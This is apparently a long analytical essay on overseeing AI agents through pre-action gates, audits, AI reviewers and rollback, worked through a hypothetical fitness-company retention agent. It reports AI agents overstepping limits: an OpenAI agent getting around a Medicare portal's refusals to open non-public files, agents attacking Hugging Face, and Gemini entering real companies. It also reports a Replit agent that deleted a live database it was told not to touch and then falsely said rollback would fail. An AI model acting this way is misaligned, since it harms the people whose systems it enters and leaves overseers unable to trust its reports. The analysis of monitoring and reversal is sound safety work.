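Even at Anthropic's rates, fewer than a third of the blocks would be correct, because permitted actions outnumber violations by about 500 to 1. That is tolerable if a false block only leads to a retry. Each day, the first stage alone would catch about two more violations but also make about 808 more false blocks. On these numbers, the company should use the first stage alone only if a violation did more than about $1,940 of harm. A disclosed diagnosis might do that much harm, but an unwanted renewal probably would not.

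At the rates Ji and colleagues found, the company would be better off without the gate. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of violations and 19.8% of permitted actions, so the company would do about as well by refusing a fifth of all actions at random. But these totals combine very different tasks. When users asked the agent to cancel jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 violations and only 6 of 57 permitted actions, which is far better than chance.

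In practice the retention agent would face both easy and hard cases. Suppose 100 of its daily actions are ambiguous, and half of the 20 violations are among them. If Anthropic's rates apply to the ordinary actions and those of Ji and colleagues to the ambiguous ones, the gate catches about 10 violations a day and makes about 57 false blocks. Ambiguous cases are too rare to change the number of false blocks much, but they can double or triple the miss rate because violations are concentrated among them. The company should therefore be fairly optimistic that a gate like this would disrupt little legitimate business, but much less optimistic about how many violations it would stop.

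### Whether people agree on the right answer

When the evidence is clear, people tend to agree on which actions are violations. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an operation such as a refund the same and changed only the evidence that it was permitted, such as whether the requester still had authority or someone had withdrawn it. Three security experts, working separately, all gave the same answer in 186 of 200 cases.

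Two of the eight gates that Jing and colleagues tested were right in all 160 scored cases, while another let through 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Some apparent successes were only default blocks. When the researchers asked a small model to report its findings in a fixed structure, at least 117 of its 160 reviews contained no decision the software could read. The system blocked the action in each of those cases, so a company that counted only blocked violations would have thought the gate was excellent.

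People agree less when nobody has spelled out the permission. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students judge whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse in 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes to delete a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. The students were unanimous in only 79 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

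Ten AI models matched the students' majority answer in 50.6% to 73.4% of the scenarios. A student matched the other two in 73.8% to 79.8%, so the best model agreed with the students almost as often as they agreed with each other. But a high score may not reflect much judgement. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for words suggesting risk, and it matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. The rule changed its answer in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the action could be undone. The retention company could easily buy a gate like this without realizing it. The gate would block messages with words like "last chance" and score well on a sample in which most manipulative messages contained them.

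The three models Pochampally tested did far better when a written policy stated exactly when the agent should ask, with accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. This favors giving the gate a detailed list of forbidden tactics for the cases its authors can foresee.

Ideally, a gate would recognize the cases it can't judge and pass them to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that this is hard too. Its classifier sorted software tools into categories so that users could forbid a whole category. When the researchers ran it ten times on ten difficult tools, five of the tools received inconsistent labels for what they do. Yet when it sorted 120 tools, its reported confidence was low enough to prompt a question to the user for only three. With simulated bans on each category, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked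 and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

All of these studies concern permission, and a user can usually say afterwards what she meant to permit. Nobody, not even the customer who received it, can settle in the same way whether a message was manipulative or degrading. Reviewers will therefore probably agree less about manipulation and dignity than the students did about permission. If so, part of any gate's measured error will depend only on who was on the panel.

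### A test that could settle the question

The retention company could test how well a gate judges manipulation on messages the agent has already sent, so that the test misleads nobody new. It would run the gate on them and give the same messages to two groups of reviewers who don't know what the gate decided. One group would receive only the material the gate had, while the other would also learn what happened next and hear from the customers. Both groups should include customers and staff, since the company's employees may be too tolerant of its sales tactics.

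If the gate disagrees with the reviewers who had the same material, its judgement is poor, and a better classifier might help. If the two groups of reviewers disagree with each other, the cause is missing information, which no classifier could make up for, so the company would need to review messages afterwards however good its gate became. If reviewers within the same group often disagree, the company has to define manipulation before it can measure anything.

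The test should also include pairs of messages that differ in one fact, such as whether the discount really ends tonight. A gate that gives both messages the same answer is probably reacting to the wording. Some cases should show the agent's earlier steps, since some violations arise from a sequence of steps.

To measure a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points, the company needs a sample with around 217 violations. If 0.2% of actions are violations, it would have to examine about 108,000 actions, or eleven days of the agent's work. At $50 for each careful ruling, that would cost $5.4 million. The company could save most of this by reviewing every message that any of several different classifiers flags, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because only it can reveal manipulation that every classifier misses.

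## Whether review can keep up with the speed and volume of AI agents

Some manipulative messages will get past any gate the fitness company builds. The company then depends on its reviewers to find them, and the reviewers may be slow. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI took almost two months to notice and another month to tell the government.

### Detecting, stopping and ruling

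Review involves three separate delays. The detection delay runs from the act until someone who could respond learns of it. The stopping delay runs from detection until the agent can no longer repeat the act. The ruling delay runs from then until someone decides whether the act was a violation and who must answer for it.

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the whole time from a violation to the finding that it was one. That single figure would be the same for a company that paused its agent within an hour and ruled six months later as for one that left the agent running throughout. But the two companies would have harmed very different numbers of customers, since

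violations before the stop = violations per day × (detection delay + stopping delay).

An agent that commits 20 violations a day will commit 300 if detecting the problem takes ten days and stopping the agent takes another five. A slow ruling adds no further violations if the company has already stopped the agent, but wronged customers wait longer for a remedy.

The company should therefore be willing to pause part of the agent's work before anyone has ruled on whether it violates a constraint. Suppose reviewers suspect that the agent's discount messages cause ten violations a day, each doing $1,000 of harm. Pausing all 1,000 discount messages would cost about $5,000 a day and, if the suspicion is right, prevent $10,000 of harm a day. If the company can't repair any of that harm, the pause is worthwhile once the suspicion is more likely right than wrong.

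### How long the delays were in 2026

The Australian case has the best-documented dates. On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused the agent certain information. The agent got around the refusals and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

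Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

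The detection delay was up to 55 days and the stopping delay at least 34, and faster software would have shortened neither by much. The agent's task was presumably over long before the portal went offline, but until then another agent could have got in the same way. OpenAI accounts for 29 of the 34 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and now thinks it better to give notice with partial information. The agency took the other five days, partly because, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports, it checked that inbox only once a day.

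Detection also depended on luck, because OpenAI found the breach in a review of old agent runs that it began only after its agents had attacked another organisation in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The government has asked why its own systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

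Nearly five months after the breach, nobody had ruled on whether it was illegal. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

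The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators had a great deal to read.

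In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test run by a firm called Irregular. Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, so it stopped before Google knew about the intrusions. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular notified the AI developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after a newspaper report. Google said in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) that it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

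| Incident | Act | Detection | Stop | First published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (OpenAI) | 15 September, when the portal went offline | 10 November (recommendations only) |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI identified its agents) | From 20 July | 26 August |
| Gemini test | May | By late July (Irregular) | May, by the agent itself | 18 September (Google's own account) |

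The Gemini case is somewhat reassuring, but a company can't rely on an agent to stop itself. ETV Bharat notes that in similar tests, Anthropic's Claude did not stop after realising it had reached real companies.

These incidents are a poor sample for estimating typical delays because they leave out violations that nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. On the other hand, the fitness company has only one agent to watch and keeps the logs itself, whereas OpenAI had to search records of billions of runs. But a break-in is easier to recognise than manipulation once somebody looks at the record.

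Reviewers can fall behind simply because there are too many cases. Services Australia had this problem with ordinary privacy breaches well before the OpenAI agent arrived. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises an official audit that found the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. Its recorded privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25. If the fitness company's panel can rule on 20 cases a day and receives 25, its backlog will reach 500 after 100 working days, and a new complainant will wait 25 working days for a ruling.

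### What a random audit can find

The simplest way to look for violations is to examine a random sample of actions. If auditors examine a share s of all actions, and k of those actions are violations, the chance that the sample contains at least one violation is about

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 20 of 10,000 daily actions are violations, a 1% audit examines 100 actions and has an 18% chance of including at least one violation on any given day. Over 30 days that chance rises to 99.8%, but each violation still has a 99% chance of being missed. On average, the audit finds six of the month's 600 violations and leaves 594 customers without a remedy.

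These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only 60%, the daily chance of finding one drops from 18% to about 11%.

Random audits are therefore much better at finding patterns than at finding particular acts. Suppose ten of the 20 daily violations come from one habit, such as inventing a deadline when a customer mentions money. The audit will include an example about every ten days on average. An auditor might dismiss one invented deadline as a fluke, but after about a month there should be three. If the company then fixes the habit, it prevents ten violations a day, including ones no auditor would have looked at.

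Without such fixes, the audit is hard to justify. At $50 for a careful ruling, it costs $5,000 a day and finds an average of one violation every five days. The earlier comparison of losses assumed that reviewers find 30% of violations. To find that many by random sampling alone, the company would have to examine 3,000 actions a day, at a cost of $150,000. With a 1% audit, the loss under reviews alone would be $19,840 a day instead of $15,200, more than the $19,485 under the inaccurate gate.

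A small audit is also slow to reveal a rise in violations. If the company raised an alarm whenever a month's audit found 12 or more violations, it would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal month. But if the number of violations doubled, it would have only a 54% chance of noticing within a month.

### Looking where violations are likely

Auditors can find more violations by concentrating on risky actions. Suppose 500 of the daily actions are messages to customers who have mentioned illness, money trouble or grief, and these messages contain 15 of the 20 violations. If auditors use 80 of their 100 checks on this group and 20 on everything else, they will find about 2.4 violations a day instead of 0.2.

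However, each of the five violations outside the risky group now has only about a 1 in 475 chance of being sampled. If the agent starts manipulating customers outside that group, audit results may improve while its behaviour gets worse. The company should keep a random sample large enough to detect this. It also has to correct for checking the risky group more often when it estimates the total number of violations.

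Reviewers can use the consequences of an agent's actions to choose what to check. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf points out that an agent can complete every request without a technical error and still make terrible decisions. He recommends linking its actions to later signs of trouble, such as rollbacks and corrections by people. The suggestion is sensible, although Assaraf has an interest in it because his company, Coralogix, sells monitoring software. The retention company could look first at renewals that customers cancelled within a week, and at messages the agent sent after the gate had refused earlier drafts.

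### AI reviewers that read everything

A company can also have an AI model read every record. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that OpenAI's models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Software can therefore search more records than any human team could read, but these figures don't show how many incidents the search missed.

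The fitness company's records are tiny by comparison. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 10,000 actions overnight for 5 cents each. It recognises 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions. People then rule on everything it flags, which comes to 16 real violations and about 100 false flags a day. This costs about $6,300 a day, or $394 per violation found, compared with $25,000 per violation for the random audit.

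If the company can repair 80% of the $1,000 in harm from each violation, it recovers $800, more than the $394 cost. But if the AI reviewer wrongly flags 5% of permitted actions, the cost rises to about $1,640 per violation, which exceeds the amount recovered. The company breaks even at a false-flag rate of about 2.3%. A false flag doesn't harm the customer, who has already received her message, but the company spends $50 on each ruling, ten times the cost of a false block in the earlier example. A quick check by a person before the careful ruling would reduce that cost.

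An AI reviewer has the same advantages over a gate as the complaints panel, and it can compare far more messages than the panel can. There may be no reason to doubt the claim that "only three places are left" when a gate checks it in one message, but there is very good reason to doubt it when a reviewer finds it in 400 messages over a month. The company would lose some of this advantage if it used the same model as both gate and reviewer.

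Nightly reading would cut the detection delay to about a day for violations the reviewer recognises, but a manager could still wait a month before acting on the report.

### Violations that nobody reports

Relying on customer complaints can reduce the work of reviewing a large number of actions, because each customer checks her own case. Complaints work well for problems that customers notice, such as a refund that never arrived, but victims of manipulation or a data leak often don't know that anything has happened.

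In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a dubious subscription service through website designs that varied in how hard they pushed people to accept. People who saw a mildly manipulative design were more than twice as likely to sign up as those who saw a neutral one, and those who saw an aggressive design were almost four times as likely. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not. A company that relied on complaints might therefore train its agent to stop using crude pressure but fail to correct the subtler kind.

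Even people who realise they have been cheated seldom tell an official body. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found in a 2021 study that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. If the retention agent's victims complained at the same rate, the company would receive complaints about roughly one of the 20 violations each day. Customers might report more violations through a complaint button in the company's app than to an outside agency, but only if they know that something is wrong.

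A demeaned customer has a different reason to keep quiet. She knows what happened, but complaining means repeating the insult to a stranger who may not take it seriously. The closest well-known figures come from workplaces. In 2016, a task force of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reported that about three in four people who experienced harassment never told a supervisor, manager or union representative. Many feared disbelief, blame or retaliation. A customer has less to fear from a fitness company than an employee has from her boss, but she also has less to gain by complaining, and she can leave.

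The company can get around part of this problem by asking customers what they believed instead of whether anyone manipulated them, because customers can report a false belief without knowing it is false. It could pick 200 customers at random from those who renewed, ask when they thought their discount would end, and compare their answers with its records. No question works as well for degrading treatment, but the company could show the messages to outsiders and ask how they would feel about receiving them.

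### How financial markets divide the work

Financial markets have dealt with fast automated agents for longer than any other field. The standard cautionary tale is Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update made its order router send more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded about 397 million shares in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

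The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) October 2013 order against Knight shows that the firm failed to catch the error early and then struggled to stop it. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff knew that something was wrong but not which part of the software to switch off. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. The SEC issued its findings more than 14 months after the trades.

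No review could have kept up with losses at that speed. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule applied to Knight in 2012, but Knight had no adequate check at the last point before its router sent orders to the market.

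Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places an order intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so a single spoofing order can look exactly like a legitimate one. Spoofing is illegal because of the trader's intention, which investigators infer from a pattern of orders and other evidence.

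The first criminal conviction under the US ban on spoofing shows how long this can take. Michael Coscia used a trading program in 2011, and a jury convicted him in November 2015. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with less than 0.1% of his large ones. The man who wrote the program testified about what Coscia had asked for. A gate that checked his first order could not have used the pattern or the testimony.

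Exchanges also cancel some trades after the fact, and they can do this quickly because they mostly apply numerical tests written in advance. Under rules that US exchanges adopted after the crash of May 2010, a trading firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review of a trade that looks like an obvious mistake, and the exchange aims to decide within about another 30. The exchange mainly considers how far the price was from a reference price, not what anyone intended. After Knight's errors, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

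The same division would suit the retention company fairly well, which could block refunds over the limit and check for manipulation afterward. But market regulators have advantages the company lacks. Trading firms keep detailed records in standard formats, and their counterparties are professionals who watch prices closely and complain when they lose money.

The company can also borrow the markets' practice of limiting quantities even where it can't judge content. It could let the agent send any new kind of offer to at most 100 customers a day until reviewers have examined a sample. If reviewers took ten days to notice that an offer was manipulative, it would have reached 1,000 people, rather than the 10,000 it would have reached at 1,000 messages a day. The gate would only have to detect that an offer is new, which is not trivial for free text but is much easier than detecting manipulation.

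### How to find out whether review keeps up

The company could test its reviewers by adding invented violations to a copy of the agent's logs, without sending anything to customers. It would then record when reviewers noticed each violation, when they ordered a pause and when they ruled. If they found 45 of 60 planted violations, their true detection rate for similar violations would probably be between about 63% and 84%. The planted violations should include subtle ones and some that show up only across many messages. The test would cover only the kinds of manipulation its designers could think of, so the company would still need random audits and customer surveys.

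The company also has to decide in advance how many violations it will tolerate before stopping the agent. If the limit is 100 and the agent commits 20 a day, the company has at most five days to detect the violations and stop it. Review that is fast enough for manipulative messages could still be useless for health data, where the company's limit is zero.

Researchers lack a record of the dates of AI agent incidents that doesn't depend on which incidents developers choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory. If the reports have to give the dates of the act, its discovery, the stop and the notification, researchers will be able to see whether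 the 89 days between the Medicare breach and the portal's closure were unusual, though the reports won't cover violations that no one has discovered.

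## What can be undone after a violation

Finding a violation helps its victim only if the company can still do something about it, and that depends on what the violation changed.

### What each remedy can reach

We can rank an agent's effects by how fully they can be remedied. The company running the agent can restore some things exactly, such as a deleted record that has a backup. It can offset other effects with a second action, such as reclaiming a mistaken refund. It can only pay compensation for some losses, such as a week in which a customer couldn't use the gym. Neither action nor payment can undo the remaining effects, such as a secret that strangers have read, a belief the customer now holds, or the humiliation of an insult.

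| What the agent did | Best remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote a customer's record | Restore the saved copy | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong version |
| Paid a refund to the wrong customer | Reclaim it or deduct it from her next bill | Fees, or the whole sum if she has left |
| Closed an account by mistake | Reopen it and pay for the lost days | The classes she missed |
| Won a renewal with a false deadline | Cancel it, refund her and correct the claim | Her worry, and perhaps the false belief |
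| Sent a degrading message | Apologise and compensate her | Her memory of it |
| Sent the surgery note to a marketing firm | Have the firm delete it, and compensate her | Whatever its staff read or passed on |

An action can have several kinds of effect, and how reversible it is depends on the one that is hardest to undo. If the front desk turned a customer away in front of her friends because her account had been closed, the company can restore the account in seconds but can't undo what happened that evening.

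Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied a similar order to 536 software tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, their draft ratings classed 115 as irreversible and 31 as exactly restorable. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with an AI assistant's help, the new ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and in 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change, which nobody can tell from a tool's name.

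### Saved copies and later work

The simplest way to undo an agent's change is to save a copy of the data, called a snapshot, before the agent acts and write it back afterwards. According to Waghmare and Sufi, this restores the original state exactly only if the snapshot is complete, the person or program undoing the change already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version.

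Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had a colleague edit it. Restoring the original erased the colleague's work every time. Another method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and when they were on the same line it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, even though the database then matched its original state.

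The retention company could easily make this mistake. If the agent garbles a customer's record on Monday and a colleague enters her new address on Tuesday, restoring Monday's snapshot will bring back the old address. The company should therefore check that the error is gone and that later changes are still there.

Even a careful rollback can't reverse what people did in reliance on the result. A gym member who learns that her account is closed may join another gym. If the first gym reopens her account a week later, its records will be correct, but she will have two memberships. Rolling back early, as stock exchanges do with mistaken trades, reduces this problem.

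### Holding effects back, or offsetting them

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on undoing agents' actions, argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to judge it in advance. It proposed letting an agent act if people could undo the action or had limited the possible damage. It noted that nobody can unsend an email after a certain time, and suggested that a user might let an agent read emails but not send them.

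Later systems delay the sending instead. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a staged commit, in which nothing takes effect until the agent has finished its task. If the retention agent used Cordon to update a customer's record and email a marketing firm, the process would go like this:

1. Cordon makes the change to a private copy of the record. The agent sees the new version, but nobody else does.
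2. It puts the email in an outbox without sending it.
3. It records which earlier results the email draws on, such as the surgery note.
4. It checks the record, the email and the agent's permissions together.
5. If everything passes, it saves the change and sends the email. Otherwise it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection completed the forbidden action in all of them, adaptations of existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The tasks covered five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, such as sending secrets outside or deleting many files at once, so the result is little evidence about manipulation. A staged commit is still a gate that needs a test for what to block, but it has the advantage of applying that test at the end of the task, when more evidence is available.

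In tests of recovery from five botched tasks, run three times each, Cordon restored the files in about four milliseconds, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, a popular version-control program, typically left 73 differences, and the work could never resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials. Auto mode lets edits to project files through unchecked because version control can reverse them. These results suggest a little caution about that, since Git restores only what it has been tracking.

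Some steps can't wait until the end, because the agent needs an answer from another company before it can continue. Programmers pair each of these steps with a second one that offsets it, called a compensating transaction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email, though the hotel may still charge a cancellation fee.

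In a test where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps did almost as well, with 16, while six other methods completed at most 7% cleanly. Atomix's advantage was clearer in a separate test of irreversible emails, where it held back all 500 invalid ones and sent all 500 valid ones. This protection works only if someone has correctly labelled emails as irreversible, and Atomix relies on other software to judge their content.

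Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also lead it to repeat actions in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back an agent's own context but can only partly roll back its effects on the world. If the retention agent pays a $200 refund and the company then restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of the refund and may pay it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several 2026 systems address this by recording which outside actions have already been carried out.

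*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems for working out the reversal. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps while it plans a task, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. A language model may write a wrong compensating step, so the company would want to test each one before relying on it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and says mechanisms for reversing outside effects are rarer still.

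### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding company Replit and had told it to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then falsely told him that a rollback would not work.

The data turned out to be recoverable. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, but in his own posts, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's spokesperson, quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, also credited saved checkpoints. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's existing documentation, a rollback covered database changes. According to the same documentation, a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

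If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on it. A company should therefore not rely on an agent's account of whether the damage it caused can be repaired. Replit has since made its agent search the documentation before answering such questions, and has started separating test databases from live ones. The separation is probably more valuable, because it keeps the agent away from live data.

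Vendors accept that rollback has limits. Rubrik, a security company, released a feature in August 2025 that takes snapshots and reverses an agent's changes to files, databases and code. Devvret Rishi, who runs its AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. That includes most of what matters to the retention company's customers, since the company sends refunds to their banks, messages to their phones and data to other firms.

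### Why holding an action can beat refusing it

If the company can't undo an action, it may be able to learn more before allowing it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why learning first is valuable. Fisher restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), using the example of a landowner who can develop land now or wait. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn later whether the land is worth more developed or preserved.

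Let D be the later value of the land if the owner has developed it, and P its later value if she has preserved it. If she develops now, she will get D whatever she learns. If she waits, she can pick whichever turns out to be higher. The value of being able to choose after learning, called option value, is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where E means the average over everything she might learn. This is never negative, because choosing with the information can't be worse on average than choosing without it. An irreversible step therefore has to offer a higher expected benefit than a reversible one before it is worth taking immediately.

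Suppose a customer asks the agent to send her health records to her new physiotherapist, but the address she gives differs from the one on the clinic's website. The company thinks her address is 95% likely to be right. A correct transfer is worth $40, and sending the records to a stranger would do $1,000 of harm. Sending them now has an expected value of 0.95 × $40 − 0.05 × $1,000, or −$12. Refusing has an expected value of $0, so a gate that can only allow or refuse should refuse.

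Suppose the gate can hold the request for a day while someone phones her. The call costs $2 and establishes whether the transfer is correct, but the delay reduces the value of a correct transfer to $35. Holding the request is worth 0.95 × $35 − $2, or $31.25.

If the company can only send or refuse, it should send once it is about 96.2% sure of the address. If it can also hold, it should send immediately only when it is more than 99.3% sure, refuse outright only when it is less than about 6% sure, and hold in between.

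Holding a message for a day works when the question is whether a discount really ends on Friday, because the company can find out with a phone call. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. Much of the information about manipulation arrives only after the company sends something, so a small trial may be more useful than a hold.

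A refusal can also preserve the option if the customer can ask again. But she has to know about the refusal, and someone has to make the phone call.

### When the reviewers take too long

Holding an action for a person to review helps only if the person decides in time. Besanson includes this condition in SARC by treating the reviewers as a queue. Let λ be the number of held actions that arrive each hour, c the number of reviewers, and μ the number of cases each reviewer can decide in an hour. The average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is

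W = P/(cμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a new case has to wait at all. As arrivals approach the reviewers' total capacity, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

Besanson compares this wait with the reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo an action without growing costs. For a held action, there is nothing to undo yet, so the window is instead how long the action can wait before the delay does damage.

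Suppose the window is ten minutes, as in SARC's purchasing example, and a reviewer takes four minutes per case on average, so μ is 15 cases an hour. If the gate holds 288 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions, 12 cases arrive each hour. The table assumes random arrivals and variable review times, as Besanson does.

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Average wait | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over ten minutes |
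|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 22% |
| 12 | 1 | 16 minutes | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 14 | 1 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 85% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 12% |

At 12 cases an hour, a single reviewer is busy only 80% of the time, but most decisions come too late. At six cases an hour, the average decision arrives well within the window, but more than a fifth are late, so the company should look at that share as well as the average wait that Besanson uses. Real queues may well be worse, because cancellations arrive in bursts, for example after a price rise. Dropping expired cases would shorten the queue, but nobody would review them.

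A second reviewer cuts the average wait from 16 minutes to under one. The company could also tell the agent about its constraints, so that it proposes fewer doubtful actions. If this cut the number of cases from 12 to six, the average wait with one reviewer would fall below three minutes. Besanson also suggests sending cases to a person earlier, but if this means sending more of them, the queue will get longer.

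When time runs out, SARC refuses the action. Besanson argues that allowing it instead would switch off human oversight exactly when reviewers are busiest. This is clearly right for the surgery note. It is less clearly right for a customer who asks to cancel an hour before her renewal date, because the company can reopen a membership more easily than it can make up for an unwanted charge that leaves her short of rent. A better default is the outcome the company can more easily reverse.

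### Apologies and changed beliefs

Some violations of dignity can be partly undone, which is a reason not to rely entirely on a gate. If an agent insults a customer, nothing can change the fact that it did, and she may remember the insult for years. But part of what is wrong with an insult is what it implies about her. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001) that a past wrong which nobody has repudiated stands as a claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. The wrongdoer can withdraw that claim by apologising, and a ruling can reject it even if the wrongdoer won't apologise.

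Courts sometimes treat recognition of a violation as a remedy in itself. In *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights held that the British authorities had violated a prisoner's rights by refusing to let him consult a solicitor. It awarded him no money because it considered the finding sufficient. The court often does award money for degrading treatment, which was not at issue in *Golder*. The ruling restores the victim's standing, and the money addresses the victim's suffering.

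The wording of an apology seems to matter a lot. In a 2003 study, the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. About 52% were inclined to accept without an apology, 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, and 35% when he only expressed sympathy. The injuries were imaginary, and willingness to settle is only a rough sign that someone feels respected, but a company that writes "we're sorry you were upset" should not assume it has repaired anything.

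The retention agent is badly placed to apologise for itself. Replit's agent called its deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but it could not compensate Lemkin or promise that Replit would change anything. A manager can do both, and she should say what the company did wrong and what it has changed. If other people saw the insult, they should see the apology too.

Unlike a refund, an apology can also cause the hurt it is meant to repair. If an auditor finds a degrading message that the customer never read, telling her about it may hurt her. If a customer was manipulated, however, the company should usually tell her, because she may still be making decisions based on something false.

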